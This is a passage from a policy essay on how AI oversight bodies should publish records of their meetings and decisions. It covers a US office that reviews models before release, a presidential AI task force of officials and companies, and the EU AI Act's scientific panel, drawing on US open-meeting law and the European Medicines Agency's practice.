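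In 1995, a special ACUS committee proposed trying a compromise. Agency members could talk privately if they published a detailed summary within five days, and in return they would stop using written votes for important matters and hold regular open meetings. ACUS closed soon afterward, and nobody ran the trial. By 2014, ACUS had reopened and was still interested in the idea. A new AI body would be a good place to try it, because its members will need to think aloud about ambiguous results and the public will need to know what they concluded.

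### An office that reviews models before release

If an office that reviews AI models has a single head, as the Commerce Department's testing center does, no federal law requires it to open its internal meetings to the public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would apply if the office set up a panel of outside experts to advise it as a group, but not if it asked the same experts for their opinions one by one.

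Congress could put a commission in charge, but that would be a slow and expensive way to get a transcript. A better option is to require a short public record of each decision. For an office that reviews a model called, say, Model X, the record should contain at least:

1. The version reviewed, and the dates on which the review began and ended.
2. Everyone outside the office who met reviewers about the model, with their employers.
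3. The staff's recommendation, the final decision and who made it.
4. The reasons, including any the decision-maker had for overruling staff.
5. Anyone who stepped aside because of a financial or personal interest, and any waiver that let someone with such an interest stay.

With one decision-maker there are no votes to report, so the third and fourth items take the place of a vote record. The office could keep successful attack prompts, unpatched flaws and design details out of the record. It could publish the rest on the day the model is released, or when the office rejects it, and would need to explain any delay.

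If Congress chose a commission, the commission should hear arguments about danger thresholds and testing rules in public, because those thresholds and rules apply to every developer. It could close its discussion of a particular test and publish the vote and reasons afterward.

### A standing council of officials and AI companies

President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, resembles such a council, but all its members are officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in October and would run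 a working group on a voluntary safety accord that AI executives had signed.

The Sunshine Act doesn't cover the task force, for the same reason it didn't cover the Chrysler board. FACA probably doesn't either, even if executives attend regularly. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that a committee still counts as officials-only unless outsiders have a vote or a veto. If the companies got a vote, Clayton could still exempt the task force, because FACA lets the director of national intelligence exempt his office's committees for reasons of national security.

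The public may see more of one part of the task force's work, a report on AI risk that it has requested from the president's science advisers. If those advisers are the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which has outside members and is subject to FACA, the council should discuss its findings in public, though a subgroup could draft the report in private.

The companies might also form a council of their own, since the accord encourages them to meet regularly on safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, expects a self-regulatory body and proposes that public-interest groups join it and be free to say publicly when it rejects their advice. FACA would probably not open such a body's meetings to the public. In 1989 the US Supreme Court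 held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that privately advised the Justice Department on judicial nominees, because the government had neither created nor controlled the committee.

Outsiders can't always tell which agency to hold responsible. When the White House launched its GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software flaws, it did not say who would manage daily operations, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted. A statute creating an AI council should name the agency that keeps its records.

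The council could reasonably close sessions on current attacks, unpatched flaws and unreleased models. It should open sessions on general standards, where companies have the most to gain by shaping the rules. For every session, including closed ones, the council should at least record the agenda, the attendees and their employers, each recommendation with the votes for and against, and the reasons for rejecting any written objection. Recusals are the most important thing to record. If the council discussed whether a type of safeguard was adequate, the record should show whether representatives of the company that sells it stayed in the room.

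### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, keep what they learn confidential and publish declarations of their interests.

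The AI Act doesn't give the public a right to attend the panel's meetings. A requester could ask the Commission for minutes and alerts under the EU's general access law, but the Commission could refuse if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest required disclosure. The Commission's case for refusing would be fairly good while it was still deciding what to do about an alert, and weaker afterward.

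The European Medicines Agency's practice is a better model than live public meetings. Its main committee on human medicines meets in private and sees companies' confidential data, but it publishes its agendas and minutes. The minutes list the participants and any limits placed on their involvement because of declared interests. Members who disagree with an opinion can have their reasons published with it.

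The AI panel could do the same. It would keep developers' files, test questions and individual remarks confidential, but could open or stream general discussions of testing methods. For each alert, it would publish at least the model's name, the experts who took part or stepped aside, the number for and against, the reasons and the AI Office's response. If naming the model immediately would help an attacker, the panel could publish the rest first and add the name once the developer has fixed the problem.

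The panel should also record the alerts it considered but decided not to send. There would otherwise be no public record of these decisions, and outsiders would most want to examine them if a model later caused harm. Some experts may hope to work for a developer one day, so the panel could protect candor by publishing the vote count immediately and the names a year later.
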